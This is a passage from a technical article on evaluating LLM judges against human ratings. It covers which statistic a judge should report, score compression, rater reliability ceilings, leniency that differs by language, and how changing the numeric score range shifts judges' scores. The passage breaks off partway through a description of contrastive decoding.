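Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a well-informed forecaster can lose to an uninformed one when the error measure doesn't match the statistic being predicted. In a simulation of 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, one forecaster predicted the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The informed forecaster won on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but lost narrowly on absolute error, 0.97 to 0.96. The values were so skewed that each day's median was less than half its mean, and predicting the median would have cut the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the error measure or the statistic they should report. Most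 judge prompts ask for a rating without specifying either.

The mode has the narrowest justification. Gneiting (2017) proves in *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* that the mode is always the best choice only if every wrong answer is penalized equally. On a 1–5 scale, predicting 1 for a text that people rated 5 would then count as no worse than predicting 4.

The mean, median and most likely value move closer together when the human label is an average. If three annotators rate the summary independently, their average rating still has a mean of 3.75, but its median and most likely value are both 3.67. The most common single rating, 3, would then no longer be the judge's best answer, even for exact match.

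*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) applied these rules to language models, using the model's own probabilities in place of the unknown human ones. In the paper's example, a model reads a product review and gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three stars and 0.4 to five. The most probable answer, which is the usual choice, is 5, but the median is 3. The tests used three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, with 16 sampled replies per item. On STS-B, using the mean instead of the model's standard output reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On Amazon reviews, using the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest.

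These gains are small, and they shrank as the models grew. They also depend on the judge's probabilities resembling the distribution of human ratings, whose mean is the score that minimises squared error. If a judge puts 90% on a 4 for almost every text, its expected score will be close to 4 however people rate the text.

### Small errors against a human-looking spread

A judge that aims for small squared errors should use a narrower part of the scale than people do. This follows from the split of mean squared error (MSE) given earlier, which *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) proves in full. Let s be the standard deviation of the human ratings, s_j that of the predictions, and r their correlation, which is positive here. If the two averages already match, the split simplifies to

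MSE = s² − 2 × r × s × s_j + s_j²

An affine map doesn't change r, so you can choose s_j freely. The derivative of the MSE with respect to s_j is 2s_j − 2rs, which is zero when s_j = rs. The error is then s²(1 − r²), the standard result for the best linear predictor, which also appears in *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010). If you instead scale the predictions to match the human spread, s_j = s and the error is 2s²(1 − r).

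| Correlation r | Spread with the smallest error | Smallest error | Error at the full human spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3s | 0.91s² | 1.40s² |
| 0.5 | 0.5s | 0.75s² | 1.00s² |
| 0.7 | 0.7s | 0.51s² | 0.60s² |
| 0.9 | 0.9s | 0.19s² | 0.20s² |

Predicting the mean human rating for every text gives a mean squared error of s², the variance of the human ratings. Rescaling the judge's scores to match the mean and spread of the human ratings gives the same error when the correlation between judge and human is 0.5, and a larger error when it is lower. At a correlation of 0.9, this rescaling is almost as accurate as linear regression.

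Suppose the human ratings and the judge's scores both average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The texts that the judge scored 5 include some that it overrated, so their average human rating will usually be below 5. The best linear prediction of the human rating for these texts is 3.5 + 0.5 × (5 − 3.5), or 4.25. Some compression of the scores is therefore correct when the aim is to keep error small.

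A narrow spread is only correct up to a point, though. The compressed judge in the earlier example had a correlation of 1 with the human ratings, so its scores should have been spread as widely as the human ratings, but they had only a fifth of that spread. You can check whether a judge's spread is too narrow by comparing s_j/s with r. If the ratio is well below r, the judge's scores are too close together, and if it is well above r, they are too far apart.

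Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) favours the opposite choice. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, point out that giving automated scores the human mean and standard deviation, a popular practice, maximises QWK. With r at 0.5, the rescaled judge has a QWK of 0.5, the best linear predictor 0.4 and a constant 0, even though the rescaled judge's mean squared error is no lower than that of always predicting the human mean.

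The full spread also matters when people want to know how many texts get a very high or low score. If human ratings follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them are more than one standard deviation above the mean. If r is 0.5 and the predictions are also normally distributed, the error-minimising judge would put only about 2% of texts above that level. A company that used this judge to report its share of excellent answers would get a figure far too low.

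The same conflict arises in restoring damaged images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) shows that a method can produce outputs with exactly the right distribution and have at most twice the smallest possible squared error, and that drawing at random from the possible originals achieves this. For the summary above, a judge that drew its score at random from the human percentages would produce scores distributed like human ones, but its squared error would be 1.98, twice the 0.99 it would get by predicting the mean.

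*A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) describes the best compromises between these two extremes. For a linear correction, the extra error is (s_j − rs)², so a spread halfway between rs and s adds only a quarter of the extra error that a spread of s would add. At r = 0.5, the halfway spread is 0.75s and the total error is 0.81s².

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect judge can't predict the random part of a human rating. The usual model treats each rating as the text's true score plus an error, where the true score is the average rating from infinitely many raters. Single-rater reliability (R₁) is the share of the variance in one rater's scores that comes from true scores. If raters are interchangeable and their errors are independent, R₁ equals the correlation between two raters' scores.

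Averaging k raters cancels some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

If R₁ is 0.5, three raters give 1.5/2, or 0.75. The remaining error in the label then lowers any correlation with it, an effect known as attenuation:

correlation with the label = correlation with true scores × √R_k

A judge that reproduced the true scores exactly would have a correlation of 1 with them, so its correlation with the label could be at most √R_k. For three raters, this maximum is √0.75, or about 0.87.

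| Raters averaged, with R₁ = 0.5 | Reliability of the label | Highest expected correlation | Smallest MSE, as a share of label variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters by simulating 10,000 essay-like responses with known true scores from 1 to 6. They also simulated 25 automated scoring systems of varying quality and 200 raters in four groups, with average correlations between raters of 0.40, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. One system matched the true scores almost perfectly, but its correlation with single raters from the 0.65 group was only 0.80, close to the 0.81 (√0.65) that the formula gives.

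They also took one good system, from a group whose scores correlated 0.91 with the true scores, and compared its scores with the average of two raters' scores. The correlation was 0.69 with raters from the lowest-agreement group and 0.86 with raters from the highest. A reader who saw these two figures in separate papers would probably conclude that one system was much better than the other, even though both figures describe the same system. Rater agreement varies in real datasets too. In a widely used set of student essays, the correlation between human raters ranges from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the essay question.

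A common remedy is to report how far a system falls short of the agreement between two humans. Loukina and colleagues found that this could still rank some near-perfect systems below mediocre ones when the systems were tested on raters of different quality. A judge can also exceed the agreement between two humans, because each human makes random errors and a good judge may make fewer. Doing so shows only that the judge is steadier than one rater. With R₁ at 0.5, two raters correlate at 0.5, but a judge that correlates 0.8 with true scores would reach 0.57 against either of them. For the example summary, two random annotators give the same rating 28.5% of the time, whereas always answering 3 matches a random annotator 35% of the time.

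Noise also inflates the spread of human ratings, so a single rater's standard deviation is a poor target for a judge. Casabianca and colleagues describe an English-test question, scored from 0 to 2, on which the standard deviation was 0.57 for an automated scoring engine and 0.63 for the first human rater. Human rating noise explains this gap, which could be mistaken for score compression. The two human raters correlated at 0.823, so the estimated standard deviation of the true scores is 0.63 × √0.823 = 0.57, the same as the engine's. After correction for human error, the engine's scores correlated at 0.993 with true scores, so their spread was almost exactly the one that minimises error.

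You make that correction by dividing a judge's observed correlation by √R_k. The result is accurate only to the extent that raters' errors are independent. If every rater favours long answers, averaging more ratings won't remove the preference, and the formulas will count it as part of the true score. A judge without that preference would then fall short of the ceiling for a reason unrelated to noise. The correction also requires some texts with two or more ratings, and the reliability estimate will be rough if there are few of them.

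### When several ratings are defensible

The reliability model assumes that each text has one true score and that raters deviate from it at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rubric can often be read in more than one way, so a careful rater may think two or more ratings are reasonable. The paper calls this rating indeterminacy. Most studies nevertheless use forced choice, where the rater has to pick one rating.

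Suppose a human rater and a judge would both accept either 3 or 4 for a set of summaries, but the human always picks 4 and the judge always picks 3. Their exact-match rate is 0%, even though they agree completely on which ratings are acceptable. They may also both pick 4 when they disagree about which ratings are acceptable, for example if the human would also have accepted a 5 and the judge would also have accepted a 2. Forced-choice ratings alone can't distinguish these cases, because many patterns of acceptable ratings lead to the same recorded choices.

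The alternative is to ask for a response set, which is every rating the rater considers reasonable. For each possible rating, you compute how often people included it and how often the judge did, then sum the squared differences.

To see whether this changes which judge looks best, Guerdan and colleagues ran nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks built from existing datasets, including SummEval. They sampled each model ten times per item with a forced-choice prompt and ten times with a response-set prompt, then estimated how often a judge that picked a negative rating would also have accepted a positive one. For fluency on SummEval, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges, so the models differed greatly in which rating they chose when both were acceptable.

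They then chose the best judge by each agreement measure and tested each choice on two practical tasks, filtering out bad texts and estimating how common a property is. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement did as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. On SummEval fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one forced-choice measure, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of the share of fluent summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

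One weakness of the experiment is that its datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how often people would have accepted a second rating, and they varied that rate over the range they had estimated for the judges. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the two full distributions of ratings, did nearly as well as response sets. The results therefore show how large the damage from forced choice could be, but measuring it on a particular dataset requires response sets that have yet to be collected.

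About 100 items with both kinds of human rating were enough to recover most of the benefit in these tests. Removing raters' doubt beforehand with a clearer task is even better, for instance by adding a well-defined "maybe" option. On a 1–5 scale, a rubric could tell raters to give the lower score whenever they hesitate between two. The method applies only to scales with a limited number of separate options, and Guerdan and colleagues exclude scoring from 1 to 100.

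### Predicting the whole distribution or a single score

A judge can avoid choosing between the mean, median and mode by predicting what share of people would give each rating. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes the usual way to compare such a prediction with human ratings. The human distribution is the share of annotators who gave each rating, and the judge's distribution is the model's probabilities for the rating tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.

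The main argument for this approach is that a single score throws information away. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) lists disagreement, uncertainty and subjectivity among the things lost. Taking the mode loses the most because, as *TrustJudge* (2025) notes, very different distributions can have the same mode. A judge might give the first of two summaries a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and the second a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. Both have a mode of 4, but their means are 4.1 and 3.2. The mean separates these two but hides other differences. If half the annotators give a text 2 and half give it 5, the mean is 3.5, which describes neither group's opinion.

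A distribution is also more useful for decisions. For the summary at the start, it shows a 10% chance that a random annotator would give less than 3 and a 55% chance of a 4 or 5. A company could send a text to a human reviewer whenever the chance of a failing grade exceeded some limit, which it can't do with only a score of 3.75. If the measure changes later, the company can compute a new answer from the same distribution without running the judge again.

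Checking a predicted distribution takes more human ratings than most datasets have. With three annotators, each rating's share can only be zero, one third, two thirds or one. In the example, 30% of annotators would give the summary a 5, but there is a 34% chance that none of the three would. A judge that predicted the true percentages would then look wrong. Averages are less affected, because errors in the shares partly cancel.

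The judge's distribution may also carry little information. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges that reason before scoring often put nearly all their probability on one rating, so their mean and mode almost coincide. Such a distribution reflects the model's confidence after reasoning, which isn't the same as how much people would disagree.

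A single score is enough when the results will only be averaged, as on a leaderboard, because the expected average depends only on each text's expected rating. A single score is also the practical choice for a dataset like STS-B when only each item's average rating is available, because those averages can serve as targets for the mean but provide little to check the rest of a predicted distribution against.

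## Comparisons with human ratings already collected

Tests on texts that people had already rated have found that some LLM judges score more strictly than people, some score more leniently, and some avoid the ends of the scale. The gap between a judge's scores and human ratings depends on the model, the task and the language of the text, so a correction that works on one dataset may fail on another.

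### Agreement varies more between tasks than between models

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, using 11 models and 20 datasets with more than 70,000 rated items. Some datasets have graded labels, such as the plausibility of a reply from 1 to 5 or the quality of a translation from 0 to 100, and others have categories, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The models received the annotators' instructions where these existed, plus an order to give one of the allowed answers without explaining it.

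GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with human ratings averaged 0.50 on the graded labels, and its kappa averaged 0.28 on the categorical ones. The datasets differ and a kappa can't be compared directly with a correlation, so these averages don't show that judges are better at graded scales.

The table gives Spearman correlations for some of the graded datasets. The last column is the average correlation between a single human rater and the combined human rating. This average is slightly inflated because the combined rating includes that rater's own score.

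| Dataset | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | Single human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Telephone dialogue (Switchboard) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.35 | 0.54 | not given |
| Chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| English–German translation, 2023 | 0.22 | 0.23 | not given |

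GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.17 to 0.82 across the graded datasets, while average correlations for the six models that almost always gave valid answers ranged only from 0.30 to 0.50. The best model varied by task. Neither reasoning before scoring nor adding examples to the prompt helped consistently.

Every model agreed more closely with non-expert raters than with experts on the graded labels. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings mostly come from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

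Rank correlations can't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) instead measured how far judges' scores were from expert grades in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They tested five models on four tasks, two of which use unpublished biology benchmarks, and compared several ways of prompting. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt. The others split the grading into separate criteria or items, had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, or used software to search for the prompt with the lowest error on synthetic examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error (MAE) as a share of the scoring range.

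| Task | Human score | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Split grading | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 1–6 | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 0–3 | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | number of rubric items met | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| Ordering DNA with an AI agent | 0–6 | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The rewritten rubric made no real difference on essays but more than quadrupled the error on harmful requests, so a prompt that works on one scale needs checking again on another. With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the DNA task, 0.188, and identical test statistics, probably because all four gave every transcript the same score. If so, a judge can be off by less than a fifth of the range on that task without distinguishing good work from bad.

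Dev and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which non-experts graded with the same rubric. On essays, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants. On biology answers, it was 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with a person.

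### What a high correlation leaves open

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three experts had each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Each model scored every answer 0, 2 or 4, then scored it again with the answer and the reference in the opposite order. The researchers divided these scores by 4 and averaged them.

In the first step, a judge needed a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 passed. In the second step, a judge failed if its average kappa with the three experts was more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. Nine of the 36 failed, including GPT-4o (correlation 0.818, kappa 0.728) and GPT-5-chat (correlation 0.809, kappa 0.720).

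The paper justifies the second step with a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 too low, and so has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. None of the 54 real judges shows this pattern. The nine that failed the second step had the lowest correlations among the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823. Raising the first threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges without using kappa.

But this is weak evidence that correlation is enough. A judge has little room to be too strict by a constant amount on a three-level scale, because it can't score below 0, while it has much more room on a 0–100 scale.

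The second step also relies on a standard deviation calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of the three experts. The paper labels four judges "super-consistent" because they exceeded the human average by more than one standard deviation, but the highest kappa among them was 0.813, only 0.012 above that average.

Most of the evidence on 0–100 scores comes from machine translation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a common method called error span annotation (ESA), in which people mark the errors in a translation and then choose a score from 0 to 100, using those errors as a guide. An older method, MQM, calculates the score from the type and severity of the errors, so an ESA score needn't match an MQM score.

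WMT, the main machine translation conference, runs a yearly contest for automatic scoring systems. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models, uses the 2026 contest's official measures to evaluate its developers' own LLM judge. All the LLM judges compared clearly outperformed older metrics such as COMET-22. On the measure for comparing translation systems, the best judge reached 0.924 and the developers' judge 0.920.

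Neither official measure tests whether a judge's 80 means the same as a person's 80. One is based on how well a judge ranks the translation systems. The other, Pairwise Difference Pearson, correlates differences between scores, which a constant offset doesn't change. A judge could score every translation 10 points too high and still place the same in the contest.

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) has better evidence on absolute agreement. It compares ESA scores from Gemini-3-Flash with those of native speakers in five languages. For French and Indonesian, both Pearson's correlation and alpha were above 0.86. Alpha falls when one side is consistently stricter, so a large offset is unlikely in these two languages. Agreement was weaker for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian, where correlations went as low as 0.73 and alpha as low as 0.63.

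The paper reports that two human annotators using ESA typically correlate at only 0.48. This comparison may make the judge look better than it is. If two raters correlate at 0.48, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with one of them at only √0.48, or about 0.69. The native speakers' ratings must therefore have been more reliable than usual, or the translations more varied in quality.

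Consistency can be misleading too, because a judge that always scores 15 points too high would look just as consistent as an accurate one. In another test, *Hy-MT3* had ten people score each translation once from 0 to 100, and had its judges score each translation ten times. The judges' scores varied far less, but the repeated scores came from the same model, while the human scores came from people with different rating conventions.

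### Judges that avoid the ends of a scale

The clearest evidence of score compression comes from a medical study, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), in which models scored images instead of text. The images came from the clock drawing test, which screens for cognitive impairment by asking a patient to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Raters score the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (an accurate clock). Zhang and colleagues chose 597 drawings, with about 100 at each human score, so that a judge couldn't do well just by favouring common scores.

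GPT-5 was within one point of the human score on 92% of the clock drawings, about as often as an image model trained on thousands of scored drawings. It did much worse at the ends of the scale, giving a 0 to only 35% of the drawings people had scored 0 and a 5 to only 22% of those they had scored 5.

Some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because when the human rating is at either end of the scale, a wrong score can only be too close to the middle. The trained image model scored 25.6% of drawings too close to the middle, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 also made larger errors overall, so not all of the gap comes from avoiding the ends of the scale.

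Zhang and colleagues tested two explanations by changing the prompt. They added 30 scored drawings, five for each score from 0 to 5, to test whether the model needed examples. They also removed all clinical terms and described the task as rating image quality, to test whether medical language made the model score cautiously.

| Prompt for GPT-5 | MAE | Within one point | Correct on human 0s | Correct on human 5s |
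|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rubric | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Clinical rubric and 30 examples | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
| Rubric without clinical terms | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and a little at the bottom. Removing the clinical terms made the scores worse, so medical caution is an unlikely cause. The errors followed the same pattern on a separate set of Thai drawings, but these were also scored from 0 to 5, so the study can't show whether a different scale would have reduced the problem.

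GPT-5 also made different errors at the two ends of the scale. At the bottom, it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, but it gave a 0 to only two of those that people had scored 1. It gave too few 0s, but those it gave were usually right. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 drawings that people had scored 5 and to 26 that people had scored 4.

Zhang and colleagues take those 26 drawings as evidence that GPT-5 could recognise excellent clocks but was reluctant to give top scores. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 couldn't reliably tell a 4 from a 5. Stretching its scores wouldn't fix that, because 60 of the drawings that people had scored 5 got a 4 from GPT-5, and any map that turned those 4s into 5s would also raise the drawings that deserved a 4.

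The study also contains evidence of offset. It treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so we can count each model's false alarms, which are drawings that the model scored 3 or below but people scored 4 or 5.

| Model | MAE | False alarms | Impaired drawings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 19% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 55% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 72% | 1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 69% | 4% |

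GPT-5.4's average error was only 0.08 points larger than GPT-5's, but it raised almost three times as many false alarms. It was much stricter around the cut-off. A clinic that switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 without changing the cut-off would send many more healthy people for further tests.

### Leniency that differs by language

A judge can also be lenient with one group of texts and strict with another. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested this with the same requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four prompted judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, with the prompt translated as well. Averaged over judges and tasks, the answers scored 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores.

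Suppose a judge scores Hindi answers 0.5 too high and Italian answers correctly, and a dataset has equal numbers of each. The judge's average bias is +0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from every score brings the average bias to zero, but Hindi answers are still 0.25 too high and Italian answers are now 0.25 too low. If the next batch is entirely in Hindi, its average will be 0.25 too high.

A separate offset for each language may not be enough either, because the shift also depends on the judge and the task. The table shows each judge's average for Hebrew minus its average for English, calculated from the averages Zhou and colleagues report.

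| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | +0.24 | +0.53 | −0.43 | +0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.30 | +0.57 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | −0.05 | +0.21 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.63 | +1.07 | +0.36 | +0.16 |

Each average covers about 100 answers, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Still, a Hebrew correction fitted to Aya's chat scores would lower its Hebrew reasoning scores, which were already lower than its English ones. Scores also differed more between judges than between languages. For the same English chat answers, Aya's scores averaged 4.42 and M-Prometheus's averaged 3.18.

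These shifts matter most when a company accepts every answer above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect mainly on reward models, which are trained to rate an answer's quality with a single number and are often used to train other models. They set one threshold for all languages at the median score. On the hard chat questions, the acceptance rates of the most and least favoured languages differed by 43 percentage points. Two newer prompted judges had smaller gaps, of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 for Qwen3-32B.

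The usual check on reward models measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Many of these models did so more than 90% of the time, but the check would not detect leniency towards a particular language. Both answers in a pair are in the same language, so any such leniency cancels out.

Giving each language its own offset reduced the reward models' average gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Part of the remaining gap is probably chance, since the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of 23 rates. But the spread of scores also differed between languages, and it was widest in English. An offset can't correct this because it moves all of a language's scores by the same amount. It also can't correct for a model scoring particular answers differently in different languages, which accounted for 19% of the variation in scores after the correction.

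Separate offsets also require knowing which language a text is in. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English. Applying the English threshold to these mixed texts raised their acceptance rate from the intended 50% to 75%.

The study has no human 1–5 ratings, so it can't show which language's scores were closest to what people would give. Hindi-speaking raters might be more generous than Italian ones. If so, removing the difference between the judge's scores in the two languages would move them further from human ratings. Checking this would require human ratings in each language.

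### Why these comparisons can't isolate the scale

Comparing results across datasets doesn't show whether one scale suits judges better than another if the texts, raters and rubrics also differ. All three differed in the RAND tests, where GPT-4.1's error was 0.038 of the range on a 0–6 scale and 0.098 on a 0–3 scale. The first scale measured how well an AI agent ordered DNA, and the second measured whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. The size of the gap also depends on the unit, because in points the two errors are nearly equal, at 0.23 and 0.29.

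The human scores on those two scales also mean different things. One biologist graded each DNA transcript from 0 to 6. For the harmful requests, three people each gave a grade from 0 to 1, and Dev and colleagues added the grades. A human score of 2 could therefore mean that two raters thought the chatbot had complied and the third did not. The judge's rubric defined a 2 as "moderate help", so a judge could follow it perfectly and still disagree with the human score.

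Comparing a judge's scores with existing human ratings can show that the judge is half a point too lenient on a dataset, but not whether it would have been less lenient on a different scale. Measuring the effect of the scale requires keeping the texts and human ratings the same and changing only the scale in the judge's prompt.

### Ratings that a judge may have seen in training

Many of these datasets have been online for years, so a model's training data may have included the human ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues list leaked data among the limits of their study. A model trained on the ratings might have memorized some of them or learned which scores are common in that dataset. Either would improve its agreement with people on the test without making it better at scoring new texts.

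The study's translation results are consistent with the worry that models saw some of the human ratings in training, but don't prove it. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores for English–German was 0.63 on the 2020 data and 0.22 on the 2023 data, and all six models in the main comparison did worse on the newer set. The older ratings had been available for longer, so they could have been more likely to appear in training data. But translation systems may also have improved between those years, leaving less difference in quality for a judge to detect, and the rating methods may have changed.

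Tests on private ratings are more informative. GPT-4.1's errors on RAND's two unpublished benchmarks were 0.120 and 0.038 of the range, while its errors on the two public ones were 0.134 and 0.098. These results show no sign that public ratings gave it an advantage, but the tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, used internal human ratings of 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. LLM judges again ranked translations better than older metrics did, so leaked ratings are unlikely to explain their whole lead.

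Collecting new ratings for old texts partly protects against memorisation. *Judge's Verdict* took its questions from sources that include well-known public datasets, but it collected its own expert scores, which earlier models couldn't have memorised. The researchers have since published those scores for 200 of the answers, so a model trained later may have seen them.

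## Experiments that change the numeric range

Researchers have had judges score the same texts on several ranges to isolate the effect of the scale. They change the scale in three ways. Shifting moves both ends by the same amount, such as from 0–4 to 1–5. Stretching widens the range but keeps the number of levels, such as from 0–5 in half points to 0–10 in whole points. Adding levels allows more scores between the same two ends. Changing from 1–10 to 1–100, both in whole points, stretches the range and also adds levels.

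Changing the numeric range affects LLM judges' scores by more than linear rescaling and rounding can explain, and for some judges the effect is large. An ideal judge would decide how good a text is and then express that on whatever range the prompt requests. Shifting or stretching the range would then make no difference after linear rescaling, and adding levels would only reduce rounding error.

### Shifting a five-point range

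Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, shifted the score range while keeping five whole-number scores. Small open models scored SummEval summaries on 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7, using G-Eval's prompt with only the numbers changed. The human labels stayed the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation with human labels, so an ideal judge would get the same correlation on all four ranges. The table shows Spearman correlations for coherence.

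| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |

The margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.06, so Qwen2.5-14B's drop from 0.468 to 0.313 is not noise, but the difference between its scores on 0–4 and 1–5 could be. Llama did best on the rarely used 3–7 range.

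The cause seems to be number preference, a model's tendency to give certain numbers regardless of the text's quality. On a 2–6 scale, Llama-3.1-8B gave most summaries a 4 and Qwen2.5-7B favoured 2. On a 3–7 scale, Qwen2.5-14B gave 4.6% of summaries a score below 3, outside the allowed range.

No range was reliably best, even within one model family. For relevance, Qwen2.5-7B's correlation rose from 0.296 on 0–4 to 0.441 on 3–7, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.496 to 0.375. On BigGen-Bench, a benchmark of varied writing and reasoning tasks, changing the range made little difference. Qwen2.5-14B's correlation stayed between 0.489 and 0.517, and Llama's between 0.336 and 0.361.

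### Ranges with negative numbers

Shifting the range can also change what a number seems to mean. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* compared scales of 1 to 7 and −3 to 3, which both have seven whole-number scores. Ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. Ten to fifteen people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted all the models' scores to that range.

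For sentiment, the shift made almost no difference. The average error was 0.41 points on 1–7 and 0.42 on −3 to 3. For toxicity, the error rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the average size of the bias rose from 0.13 to 0.31 points, mostly because judges overestimated how toxic the sentences were.

The paper's explanation is that 0 reads as "neutral". That suits sentiment, which runs from negative through neutral to positive, but toxicity runs from none to a lot, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3. If a judge gives it 0 to mean "no toxicity", the score lands in the middle of the range and converts to 4 out of 7. Longer prompts that explained what the scores meant reduced the problem.

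Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, found the same weakness with a larger set of scales. Five models from 2026, including GPT 5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The 16 scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either whole numbers only or any value in the range. Changing one of these features moved scores by about 10% of the range on average. When the researchers divided the range into low, middle and high, the change also moved about 20% of texts into a different category. Toxicity scores moved most, especially when the change introduced negative numbers.

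Some of that movement is unavoidable. If exact scores are evenly spread, rounding them to a three-point scale moves them by 12.5% of the range on average, even for an ideal judge. But rounding can't explain the effect of negative numbers, because the −5 to 5 and 0 to 10 scales have the same number of levels.

People react to negative numbers too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which people chose the lower half of a scale less often when it ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. Respondents took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of a quality, and 0 to mean only its absence.

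A detailed rubric didn't make scores more stable in this study, although longer prompts helped in the ten-model comparison. The rubric here split toxicity into several dimensions, while the longer prompts described the individual scores and gave scored examples, so the benefit may come from describing the scores.

### Contrastive decoding

Fujinuma proposes removing number preference by using a second, smaller model. Models from one family tend to favour the same numbers. On 0–4, for example, the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 both favoured 2, while people most often gave the equivalent of a 3. If a small model has the preference but little ability to judge, subtracting its output from a larger model's should remove the preference and keep the judgement. The method, contrastive decoding, has four steps:

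1. Give the same prompt to a main model and a smaller assistant model from the same family.
2. Read each model's probability for every possible next token, including the score digits.
3. For each token, compute log p_main − λ × log p_assistant.
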